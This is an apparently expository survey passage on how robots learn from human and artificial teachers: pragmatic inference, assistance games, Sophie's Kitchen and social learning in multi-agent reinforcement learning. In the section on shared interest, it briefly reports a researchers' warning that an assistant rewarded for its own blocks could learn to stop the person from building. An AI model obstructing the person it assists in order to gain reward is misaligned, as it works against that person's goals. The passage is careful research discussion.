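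However, the third step is fragile. The person prefers to put her block on top for the tall shape only because a literal robot might make a mistake when left in doubt. If that robot always chose its best action, it would build the tall shape after either move, and she would have no reason to prefer one. If it chose with β = 10, the better move would gain her only about 0.003 points over the other, in a game where a correct shape earns 2. The proof assumes that she acts on any difference, however small.

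### When the robot is wrong about the person

A pragmatic robot's conclusions are justified only if the person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens if the robot is wrong about that. They call a person literal if she simply does the task, and pedagogic if she chooses actions to inform a literal robot.

The block game shows what is at stake. If people want the wide shape 20 percent of the time, as the robot expects, and never make mistakes, the four pairings build the right shape this often:

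| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80 percent of the time with anyone. The pragmatic robot is always right with a pedagogic person. But a literal person who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide one.

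Milli and Dragan proved that the pairings come out in the same order, apart from possible ties, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. The pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person does best, followed by the literal robot with a pedagogic person, the literal robot with a literal person, and the pragmatic robot with a literal person. The proof is short:

1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with her.
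2. A pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with her.

Treating ordinary behaviour as a lesson is therefore worse than treating a lesson as ordinary behaviour. But which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. In the block game, the pragmatic robot performs better if more than half of them teach.

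Milli and Dragan then had both robots infer the reward function from the Do and Show demonstrations in Ho and colleagues' tile game. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with players who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with players who were. Contrary to the theory, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with players who were teaching.

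The pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal robot when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from that model. Some seem to have hardly taught at all. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of players who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of those who were supposed to be teaching. Simulating that mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 percent, still higher than the literal robot's. Something else about the real teachers must explain the rest of the gap, but Milli and Dragan couldn't identify it.

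The robot also inferred the rewards no more accurately when it used a blend of the literal and pedagogic models, even though the blend predicted the teachers' moves much better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict well by getting the frequency of unambiguous actions right and still be wrong about the ambiguous ones, which are the only ones that could mislead the robot. If people take an action only when they have goal B, for example, that action reveals goal B no matter how often the model predicts it.

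This is a serious objection, although the data are limited. They come from a single game in which people taught another person, not a robot, and the literal robot's advantage with the teachers wasn't statistically significant. Still, pragmatic inference brought no measurable benefit even with people who had been asked to teach. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that human observers of the same game gained little from knowing that a player was teaching.

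Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, and so gives her more control, even if its model of her is wrong. That is true in their block game, where nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot. But only people who know the signal benefit from this control, and those who don't will get the wrong shape more often. Someone who uses the same robot every day could learn the signal from its mistakes, but a first-time user probably couldn't.

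### Artificial teachers and learners with 35 goals

When the teacher and learner are both programs, researchers can train each to be as pedagogic or pragmatic as they like. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* describes a toy version of such an experiment, with two goals that involve drawing coloured balls. Drawing orange then pink achieves both goals, while pink then orange achieves only the first. A teacher trained to make its goal clear avoids drawing orange then pink when demonstrating the first goal.

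*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* describes a larger test with simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 possible arrangements. A naive teacher learned only to reach every arrangement, while a pedagogical teacher also earned a bonus for making its goal clear. For pairs of goals that a single demonstration could satisfy, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64 percent of the time and the pedagogical teacher's 9 percent.

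The learner watched a demonstration, guessed the goal, found out from the teacher whether it was right, and then practised. A pragmatic learner also received a bonus when it could infer its own goal from its own attempt. The averages over five training runs, in percent, were:

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred (100 demonstrations per goal) | Goals reached (100) | Goals inferred (1,000) | Goals reached (1,000) |
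|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9 | 50.2 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 96.6 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 94.5 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2 | 89.4 | 84.7 | 97.1 |

The pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner did best throughout, but their advantage was much larger when demonstrations were scarce. Scarce here still meant 100 demonstrations per goal, or 3,500 in all, and no pairing mastered every goal with fewer.

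With the naive teacher, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one. This only seems to contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, because "pragmatic" has a different meaning here. This learner practises making its own behaviour easy to interpret and doesn't assume that the teacher is trying to help, so it can't make the mistake that Milli and Dragan warn about. The researchers acknowledge that neither program has a model of the other, so the teacher can't adapt a demonstration to a particular learner.

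### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled one with more than 10^400 possible goals in *AssistanceZero*. In their game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each error.

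PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions and estimates how well the game is going. A search algorithm, adapted from the one AlphaZero used for chess and Go, then uses those predictions to test possible sequences of moves.

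Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants with a simulated person. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26 percent of the house on average and reduced the person's block actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate first simulated builders and then an expert human helper built 3 percent. Real people rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. Some were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

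Here an ambiguous action became informative in a much larger game. Removing one block might mean only that this block is wrong, but the assistant treated it as a correction to the whole wall. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't have to decide whether people are literal or pedagogic, because they trained the assistant with a simulated person based on recordings of real players. In half of the recordings, the player had a human helper.

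They suggest treating a conversation with a language model as a similar game, in which the messages are the actions and the user's task is the hidden goal. A model trained this way would have a reason to ask what the user means, because its reward would depend on the finished task rather than on how good each answer looks. They haven't yet tried this.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what partners can guarantee when they start without a shared language and have to develop one over many rounds. The person's preference can change from round to round. Even with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion ways to pair a policy for the person with one for the assistant.

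Their algorithms run in reasonable time and, over enough rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Coordination is therefore hard even when the partners want the same thing. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, which real people won't do.

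### What the game assumes

Assistance games assume that the players share an interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has his own wishes. They argue that in AI, the conflict arises only because the robot doesn't know what the person wants, since anyone who could write down the right reward function could program it into the robot.

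This shared interest is better read as a design goal than as a fact about the robots people will actually use. While trying to get PPO to work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that such an assistant could learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Members of a household can also want different things, and a company that rents out a robot cheaply to collect data wants something its customers may not. The game also leaves out teachers who deliberately mislead the learner.

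It also assumes that the person knows θ. Suppose she keeps wooden spoons out of the dishwasher because she wrongly believes that hers would crack. The robot will learn a rule against wood, although she wants clean, undamaged spoons. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that more demonstrations can't remove this kind of error. They bring the robot closer to the reward function that best explains her behaviour, which isn't quite the one she would endorse. A person may also discover what she wants only by seeing what the robot does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change, but not in response to earlier rounds, and prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits if preferences can depend on those rounds.

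Someone who knows what she wants may still fail to demonstrate it, because she is thinking about something else or because the movement is awkward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for such gaps in demonstrations. If a person always holds a cup upright but carries it sometimes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it, the robot treats the distance as uncertain. She may have forgotten about the laptop, or she may not care how close the cup gets, so the robot has to ask. It explains in words what it is uncertain about and requests demonstrations that address it. This recovered the person's reward function significantly better than asking at random or just collecting more demonstrations.

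Finally, the robot needs an accurate model of how the person acts. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with real players, who on average had built 25 percent of a house after 3 minutes and 95 percent after 20. A model trained only to maximise reward, as an ideal expert would, had built about 80 percent after 3 minutes. The best behaviour-cloned model predicted individual moves well, but its mistakes accumulated and it had built only 71 percent after 20 minutes. The researchers chose a model that combined cloning and planning, which had built 26 percent after 3 minutes and 91 percent after 20. It relied on recordings of only five people over 18 sessions, so it may not represent players who build very differently.

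The person needs a model of the robot, too. Yuan and Zhu (2023), in *Communicative Learning*, argue that efficient teaching requires both partners to estimate what the other knows and keep track of what they know in common. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied how the teacher's estimate goes wrong. In their example, one member of a family teaches a robot on Monday where the cutlery goes, and another corrects the position of the mugs on Thursday. The first person then teaches the robot where the mugs go, which it has already been taught.

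In this setting, a teacher shows the robot two ways of doing something and says which is better. A robot that chooses its own comparisons can expect to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities each time, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a comparison that rules out three quarters. In simulation, a teacher who knew exactly what the robot believed needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own comparisons. Part of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons.

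Mirenzi and Admoni had the robot show the teacher what it had already learned by offering a comparison of its own. This comparison either summarised the robot's belief or was the one that would best correct the teacher's misunderstanding of that belief. In a study in which 101 people took turns with a simulated co-teacher, the targeted comparisons brought the robot closest to the true reward function by the end. On the improvement from people's own turns alone, however, these comparisons were better than no comparison but no better than the summary. To choose a targeted comparison, the robot has to estimate what the teacher thinks it knows, and it does so by assuming that she takes in every comparison and updates her beliefs exactly as it would.

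## Socially guided machine learning: robots taught by ordinary people

Few people keep track of a robot's beliefs that carefully. Most owners of a household robot won't know how it learns and will probably teach it much as they would teach a child. In the mid-2000s, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab proposed designing learning systems around this habit and called the approach socially guided machine learning.

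Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, describe teaching as a partnership in which each side makes the other's job easier. The teacher directs the learner's attention and keeps the task manageable. The learner shows what it has understood, what it is unsure of and what it is about to do, so that the teacher can decide what to teach next. Thomaz and Breazeal call this transparency. They also claim that social skills would make the machine learn better, as well as making it more pleasant to use.

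### Sophie's Kitchen

Researchers built a computer game about baking a cake to find out how untrained people teach. Sophie, a simulated robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. Sophie has to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven, which takes about 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt.

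Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate of Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from an action, and updates it each time Sophie acts:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the latest reward, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The learning rate α, which was 0.3, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ was 0.75. Players gave rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up for praise or down for punishment. They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it. The clicks did not affect the learning, but they helped the researchers work out what players meant.

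*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), a doctoral thesis, reports how 18 people played. Fifteen of them praised the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Nothing had yet been done with it that deserved praise, so they presumably meant that Sophie should pick it up. The algorithm instead credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done. If Sophie had just turned to the shelf and all its estimates were still zero, praise of +1 would raise the value of turning there to 0.3 and leave the value of picking up the bowl at zero.

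About 70 percent of the messages were praise, and most players favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was getting little right. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that players may also have favoured praise because punishment had no immediate visible effect, so Sophie seemed to be ignoring it.

The researchers expected players to tire of giving feedback, but the number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Many players said they gave more feedback once they saw that it was helping. They also tended to stop clicking on objects, and several said, correctly, that the clicks didn't seem to work. Players were adjusting their teaching to the learner, even though they knew nothing about Q-learning.

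### Why feedback isn't reward

In Q-learning, each message from the teacher counts toward a total that the robot learns to maximise. But a teacher who praises a step usually means that the step was right, and doesn't expect the learner to collect as much praise as possible.

Suppose a robot is three steps from a goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode. A teacher gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the discount is 0.95. Walking straight to the goal earns

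1 + 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 2.85.

Stepping forward and back for ever earns

(1 − 0.95 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 5.38.

The best policy is for the robot to take two steps towards the goal and then move back and forth just short of it, which earns about 6.12. A robot that maximises reward therefore learns never to reach the goal, even though the teacher's feedback was sensible at every step.

Raising the penalty for each step back above about 0.85 would prevent this, because the robot would then do best by finishing. But teachers would have to punish a mistake almost as strongly as they praise a correct step, and Sophie's players tended to praise more than they punished.

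A lower discount also works. With Sophie's discount of 0.75, walking to the goal earns 2.31 and stepping back and forth earns 1.43. But the learner then gives very little weight to distant results. A reward of 1 for a cake that takes 28 actions is worth about 0.0004 at the start, so the learner has to rely almost entirely on the teacher's comments along the way.

A 2019 paper by Ho and colleagues, cited in *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), supports the distinction. It found that teachers use feedback to communicate what they want done, rather than as reward. A learner that interprets feedback this way tries to infer what behaviour the teacher wants, so it has no reason to repeat a cycle of actions to get more praise.

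TAMER, a method developed by Knox and Stone, avoids the loop by ignoring future feedback. It learns to predict how the teacher would rate each action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. In the example, it predicts +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it always goes forward and reaches the goal. The teacher has to think ahead for it, because TAMER will walk into a dead end if each step toward it earned praise.

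COACH, by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats feedback as a comment on how much better or worse an action was than the learner's usual behaviour. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π_θ(a | s),

where f is the feedback and the last term is the direction of change that makes action a more likely. Praise makes an action more probable, punishment makes it less probable, and silence leaves it as it was. A teacher can therefore stop praising a step that has become routine without undoing the lesson. If the teacher of a Q-learner did that, the estimated value of the step would fall.

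COACH suits a teacher whose praise tapers off as the learner improves. Not everyone teaches this way. Sophie's players gave feedback more often as training went on, at least for the first three quarters. Most of them also, at some point, praised something the learner hadn't done yet, and neither method, in this simple form, can interpret such praise.

### Three changes to the learner

Thomaz and Breazeal proposed three changes in response to what the players had done, and Thomaz tested each one in the game.

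The first was a separate channel for guidance, which let players mark an object with a yellow square before Sophie acted. Sophie then chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Praise and punishment worked as before. A player who wanted Sophie to pick up the bowl could now mark it without rewarding the wrong action.

The second was gaze. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at each object involved in the actions it currently rated about equally high. If it looked at several objects rather than one, it had no clear favourite and help would be useful.

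The third was a response to punishment. In ordinary Q-learning, punishment lowers the estimated value of an action, but the player sees no result until Sophie returns to the same state, which may take a long time. In the new version, Sophie also undid the punished action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up.

| Change | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
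| Guidance | Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Guidance | Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Gaze | Share of guidance given when Sophie had three or more good options | 36% | 48% |
| Gaze | Share given when it had three or fewer | 85% | 79% |
| Undo | Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Undo | Actions needed | 256 | 224 |

The guidance study took place in a laboratory and the others online, so readers can compare figures within a row but not between rows. The two shares for gaze add up to more than 100 percent because both include cases with exactly three options.

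Guidance made the largest difference. When players could give it, Sophie needed less than half as many actions and explored about half as many different situations. Thomaz counted actions rather than minutes, and the saving in people's time was probably smaller. Sophie waited a second and a half for guidance before each action, which adds about nine minutes over 368 actions.

The undo response reduced failures by 37 percent among 97 players, which would matter a lot for a robot that can break things. The total number of actions also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

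The evidence on gaze is weaker. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, and by a two-tailed test the rise from 36 to 48 percent would just miss the usual threshold for significance. Sophie also paused longer when it was uncertain, because it had more objects to look at, which gave players more time to offer guidance. Some of the effect may come from the pause rather than from what people read in Sophie's gaze. The comparison measured when players gave guidance but didn't test whether the better timing made Sophie learn faster.

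### Robots that show what they have understood

Thomaz also tested transparency on Leonardo, a humanoid robot built for expressive movement. Participants had to teach it the names of three coloured buttons and then get it to switch them all on. For half of the participants, Leonardo looked where they pointed, nodded to answer questions, and shrugged when it hadn't understood. For the rest, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button, and reported on its state only when asked.

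Eighteen sessions were usable, nine with the expressive robot and nine with the impassive one. People took an average of 105 seconds with the expressive robot and 176 with the impassive one, a difference that was not quite significant. In sessions with at most one error, people were no faster with the expressive robot (90 seconds against 82). In sessions with two or more, they took 112 seconds with it and 293 with the impassive one. These groups are very small, but the video recordings suggest a reason for the gap. If someone pointed to the blue button and the expressive Leonardo kept looking at the red one, the person could see the mistake coming and would quickly name the red button instead. With the impassive robot, people didn't notice the wrong label until Leonardo pressed the wrong button, and by then it was hard to tell what had caused the mistake.

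People who taught the impassive robot compensated by testing it more often. They asked it to point to a button 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 times among people who taught the expressive robot. So the expressive robot's transparency reduced the need to test what it knew.

A learner can also ask for particular lessons. In *Why Robots Should Be Social*, de Greeff and Belpaeme (2015) had 38 people teach a robot with an animated face to sort animals into classes such as fish and insects. In each of 50 rounds, the person chose one of three animals and named its class, and the robot guessed which animal the person had chosen. For half the teachers, the robot first looked at the animal least like anything it had learned and said something like "This one looks interesting".

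Those teachers chose the robot's preferred animal 56 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The robot guessed right in 62.6 percent of rounds, compared with 56.6 percent for the other group. That fits the idea that following the robot's requests helped it learn, but within the group there was almost no correlation between how often a teacher followed them and how well the robot did. The score also covers only the animals each teacher picked, so the robots weren't all tested on the same ones. The benefit appeared mainly with women as teachers, but each subgroup had only about ten people, so that difference needs replication before it is used in robot design.

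### What teachers add to exploration

A robot can learn a good deal by trying things out on its own. In *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) compared this with learning from a teacher, using Junior, a robot about ten inches high that could poke and grasp. Junior had to learn what these actions would do to five objects: two balls, a cube, a longer block and a round box with a lid.

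For the systematic data, the experimenters placed each object at quarter-inch intervals and in several orientations, which took 756 trials. For the social data, 14 people decided what to put in front of Junior, where to put it, and how long to continue. They tended to start with something easy to grasp and to stay with one object until something happened. Rare effects, such as a ball rolling or the lid coming off, were about twice as common in the social data as in the systematic data.

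The researchers then trained classifiers to predict each effect. Those trained on the social data predicted rolling and opening better than those trained on the systematic data, and lifting and moving about as well. The systematic data contained so few opened boxes that a classifier trained on them nearly always predicted that the box would stay shut. The test used equal numbers of successes and failures, which lowers the score of such a classifier. It would be right more often if boxes rarely opened, but it still wouldn't help a robot open one.

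One participant discovered that if a ball was in front of the open box, Junior would grasp it and drop it in. The participant found this by playing around, with some idea of what boxes are for. Thomaz and Cakmak estimate that a systematic search covering this case would need about 67,000 trials with pairs of objects, of which about five would succeed.

Human teachers also overlook some of what a robot can do. Four of the 14 never noticed that poking could tip an object over, and most didn't realise that Junior could grasp things placed very close to it. One person's session was also often too short to teach everything, and the pooled data from all 14 generally gave better results.

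Junior also looked up at the teacher when it couldn't centre an object in its view. On average, people who got this signal fixed the problem in 11.7 seconds, compared with 13.6 for those who didn't. The difference was significant only when the researchers left out one unusually slow participant. None of the participants who saw the signal could say exactly what was wrong, but they moved the object anyway, which was enough to fix the problem.

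A robot that can both explore and accept teaching should do better than one that does only one of these. Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, describe a version of Leonardo that explored a puzzle box by itself but would also take suggestions. Nine people taught it, and the researchers compared the results with sessions in which it explored alone. With a teacher, it reached one of the target effects after 3.6 actions on average instead of 11.2, and it could later open the box from 1.6 of five starting positions instead of 0.6. Alone, it learned more tasks (10.4 against 7.6), including some that nobody had thought of teaching. Six of the twelve differences the researchers tested were significant, including these three.

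The same paper compares ways of learning from a partner who isn't necessarily teaching. Small robots had to find out what made a sound while another robot handled objects nearby. The learner could try whatever objects its partner had touched, copy the partner's actions, use the objects that had made a sound but in its own way (emulation), or copy both the object and the action (imitation).

When only a few objects could make a sound, strategies that directed the robot to the right object worked best, and copying actions alone did badly. Copying actions worked better when only a few actions were effective. Imitation worked well in every setting, but the researchers don't recommend relying on it alone, because it needs a full demonstration and a partner with a similar body. They tested these strategies one at a time and left building a robot that combines them to future work.

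### What people would do if nothing stopped them

Sophie's players had only a mouse and two kinds of message, so their play showed only some of what they wanted to do. Hilpert and colleagues did without an interface. They showed 34 people videos of two robots learning by trial and error, one to clean a room without breaking vases and the other to push a box of medication across a table. Each person saw both robots at an early, middle and late stage of learning and said in their own words how they would help, which produced 204 responses.

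The researchers used these to build a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is something in the robot's behaviour that prompts the teacher to step in. An objective is what the teacher wants to change, and a signal is how the teacher communicates it. A strategy is the teacher's overall approach. One person, for example, wanted to encourage shorter, more precise movements because the arm "sometimes moved dramatically horizontally". The sideways movement is the trigger, precision is the objective, the advice is the signal, and the strategy is to coach the robot as it goes along.

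Praise and punishment, corrections, and demonstrations are signals familiar from earlier research. But people also wanted to tell the robot facts, such as where the furniture was, and sometimes to leave it alone on purpose. Many didn't want to coach the robot at all. Some would have added a sensor or a better gripper, and others would have made the task easier by removing a few vases. A robot that accepts only praise and punishment can't use these other kinds of help.

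The participants watched and could not intervene. Hilpert and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because people who teach a real robot start to compensate for its quirks, which hides what they would naturally do. But the participants also never had to carry out a plan or see it fail. Imagining a new gripper takes no effort, and the wording of the question, which began "If you could", encouraged it. Sophie's players changed how they taught within a single session, so the responses in this study are better evidence of how people would start teaching than of how they would end up teaching. One researcher did most of the coding, although others reviewed it.

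Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, examine the mismatch between teachers' expectations and the robot's learning that makes teachers change how they teach. Their scale classifies a robot by how often it learns during teaching: never, once at the end, after each episode, or continuously. They apply the scale both to how often the robot actually learns and to how often the teacher can see it learning. Both ratings are necessary because they can differ. Sophie, for example, updated its estimates after every action, but many players thought it learned in sudden stages, because its improvement became visible only when it started again after a failure.

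They then classified 20 published studies. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, yet its gaze and responses led people to exaggerate their movements and change their timing, which was extra work with no benefit. In another study, a robot that learned only at the end moved to a new position between demonstrations. People responded by giving more varied demonstrations, and the robot learned better. A signal can therefore be useful even if it gives a false impression of when the robot is learning, as long as it leads people to give the examples the robot needs. The 20 studies came from one reference list and differ in many other ways, so these patterns need testing before they can be treated as established effects.

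A learner's gaze shows its state to the teacher, regardless of what the teacher already believes. The robot described by Mirenzi and Admoni corrects the teacher's beliefs about it. In their simulations, teachers who took turns needed 1.1 rounds for each feature that the reward depended on, and the robot's corrections reduced this to 0.95. A perfectly informed teacher needed about 0.8.

The effects were small with real people. Participants also had to paraphrase each statement before they could continue teaching, and few owners would tolerate that at home.

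### What large datasets leave open

Sophie and Junior started with almost no knowledge, but a robot can now learn from enormous numbers of recordings before it meets its owner. Some, like the HOST system, can pick up a new skill from one video. Patient, interactive teaching might therefore have been a workaround for a shortage of data.

That is largely right for general knowledge about objects. People no longer need to show each new robot that balls roll and lids come off, because ordinary video contains many examples. The estimate of 67,000 trials applies to blind, systematic exploration, so it doesn't count against large datasets. The people in a video have already chosen which things to handle and how, as Junior's teachers did. Guidance in Sophie's Kitchen would probably help less if the robot already knew what an oven was.

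More data can't settle what a particular household wants. In Mirenzi and Admoni's study, people taught a robot where to put a cup in relation to a plate. Suppose that 70 percent of households put it on the right and 30 percent put it behind. A robot trained on all of them will put it on the right, and will be wrong in three homes out of ten. Further recordings will make the 70 percent more precise without revealing which kind of home this is. But if the owner puts the cup behind the plate once, and people follow their own preference nine times in ten, the probability that she wants it there rises from 30 percent to

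0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79 percent.

Large datasets may even make transparency more important. Mirenzi and Admoni's teachers wasted lessons because someone else had taught the robot while they were away. Similarly, the owner of a robot trained on millions of recordings never saw much of what it was taught. She might spend an evening teaching it to put glasses in the upper rack, which it could already do, and not think to mention the wooden spoon.

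## Learning from other artificial agents

A robot or program may also work alongside artificial agents that already know the job. Those agents are usually just doing their own work while the learner watches, not trying to teach it.

### When a skilled neighbour is no help

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether reinforcement-learning agents would pick up skills from experts that happened to share their environment. In their game, Goal Cycle, three identical-looking goal tiles lie on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and 1 for each further tile in the right order, but loses 1.5 for a tile out of order. It has to work out the order again in each episode. Each agent collects only its own points, so an expert gains nothing by helping. Agents turn from red to blue as they earn points and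 back to red after a mistake, so a learner can see which others are doing well.

An agent that has reached one tile and guesses the next will be right half the time and lose 0.25 points on average. A skilled agent would learn the order from its first mistake and then earn points for the rest of the episode. An untrained agent isn't that systematic, and the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop after one tile. Every agent that trained alone ended up doing this.

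With ordinary reinforcement learning, agents that trained beside experts did no better. A policy-gradient method, the kind used here, changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

Σ_t R_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t),

where R_t is the reward still to come after step t. Suppose a learner sees an expert open a door with a key but never gets through the door itself. Every R_t is zero, so the whole sum is zero, and the learner's policy doesn't change at all.

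Ndousse and colleagues also trained the learner to predict its next view from its current view and action. The prediction can be wrong even when the reward is zero, so seeing a door open now changes the network. The expert is also part of the view, so good predictions require some idea of where the expert will go. The learner still chooses its actions for its own reward and is not instructed to copy the expert.

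With this addition, most training runs produced a learner that outscored the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful learners waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed the expert. When mistakes carried no penalty, learners didn't come to rely on experts.

The researchers then put the learners, without further training, into a game with four tiles and two larger worlds where walls hid a single goal, each with new experts present. The social learners easily outperformed both agents trained alone and agents trained to imitate, because they had learned to take cues from whichever agent was playing well. The imitators had learned only to reproduce how the experts played the original game, and they did worse in all three new environments than those experts did.

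Learners that always trained alongside experts eventually stopped exploring when alone. One of them switched partway through training to a mixture of 75 percent solo and 25 percent social episodes. It kept its ability to learn from experts, and when alone, it outscored agents that had only trained alone.

### Following, then remembering

Those learners could follow an expert but couldn't repeat what it had done after it left. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built at Google DeepMind that can do both. In cultural transmission, agents pass behaviour or knowledge to each other by social learning, so it can outlast the agent that found it.

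The DeepMind team moved the game into a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in a hidden order, which it can follow in either direction. The layout and the order change each episode, so memorising a route in training doesn't help. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

To measure transmission, the team compared the agent's scores with an expert present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half), and not at all (A_solo). With E as the expert's own score, the measure is

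CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E.

If the expert scores 20, four idealised agents would come out as follows:

| Agent | A_solo | A_full | A_half | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order by itself | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows but doesn't remember | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 |

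A score of 0.75 can therefore mean two different things. The team acknowledged this in an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and for this reason also tested memory separately.

The agent learns by reinforcement learning with five additions. To find out which were necessary, the researchers trained versions that lacked them:

| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
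|---|---|---|
| Memory | Carries information from one moment to the next | Scores zero |
| Expert | A scripted bot visits the spheres in the right order | Scores zero |
| Attention loss | In training, the network must predict where the other player is | Scores zero |
| Expert dropout | The bot disappears and reappears at random within an episode | Follows but doesn't remember |
| Automatic domain randomisation | Worlds become harder as the agent improves | Hardly learns in complex worlds |

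The attention loss has much the same purpose as the prediction task in the earlier game. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the set minimal, but only for this kind of world. They expect that a simpler world or a stronger learning algorithm might make the attention loss unnecessary.

In an easy world with four spheres, the agent went through four stages. At first it wandered about. Then it learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route, and CT approached 1. Finally CT fell back towards zero while the agent's score kept rising, because it had learned to test possible orders for itself. It overtook the bot, which always went through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

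An agent that trained without a bot never learned to experiment like this, and instead learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Following the bot apparently gave the other agent enough early success for reinforcement learning to build on. In the full system the worlds keep getting harder, so copying remains worthwhile and the agent doesn't reach the fourth stage.

The finished agent could repeat a route for several times the length of the demonstration. Both directions around the spheres earn the same points, so the researchers could check that the agent was using the demonstration. Over 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. It also learned from human demonstrations, although these were recordings of a single member of the team.

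When the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent also copied that order and kept following it after the bot had left, even though each wrong sphere loses a point. Bhoopchand and colleagues explain that the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. They suggest training it with a mix of experts, including some with other goals, so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore instead. It is also unclear whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path through the world. Moving the spheres as the expert leaves would show which it remembers.

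### Passing knowledge down a chain

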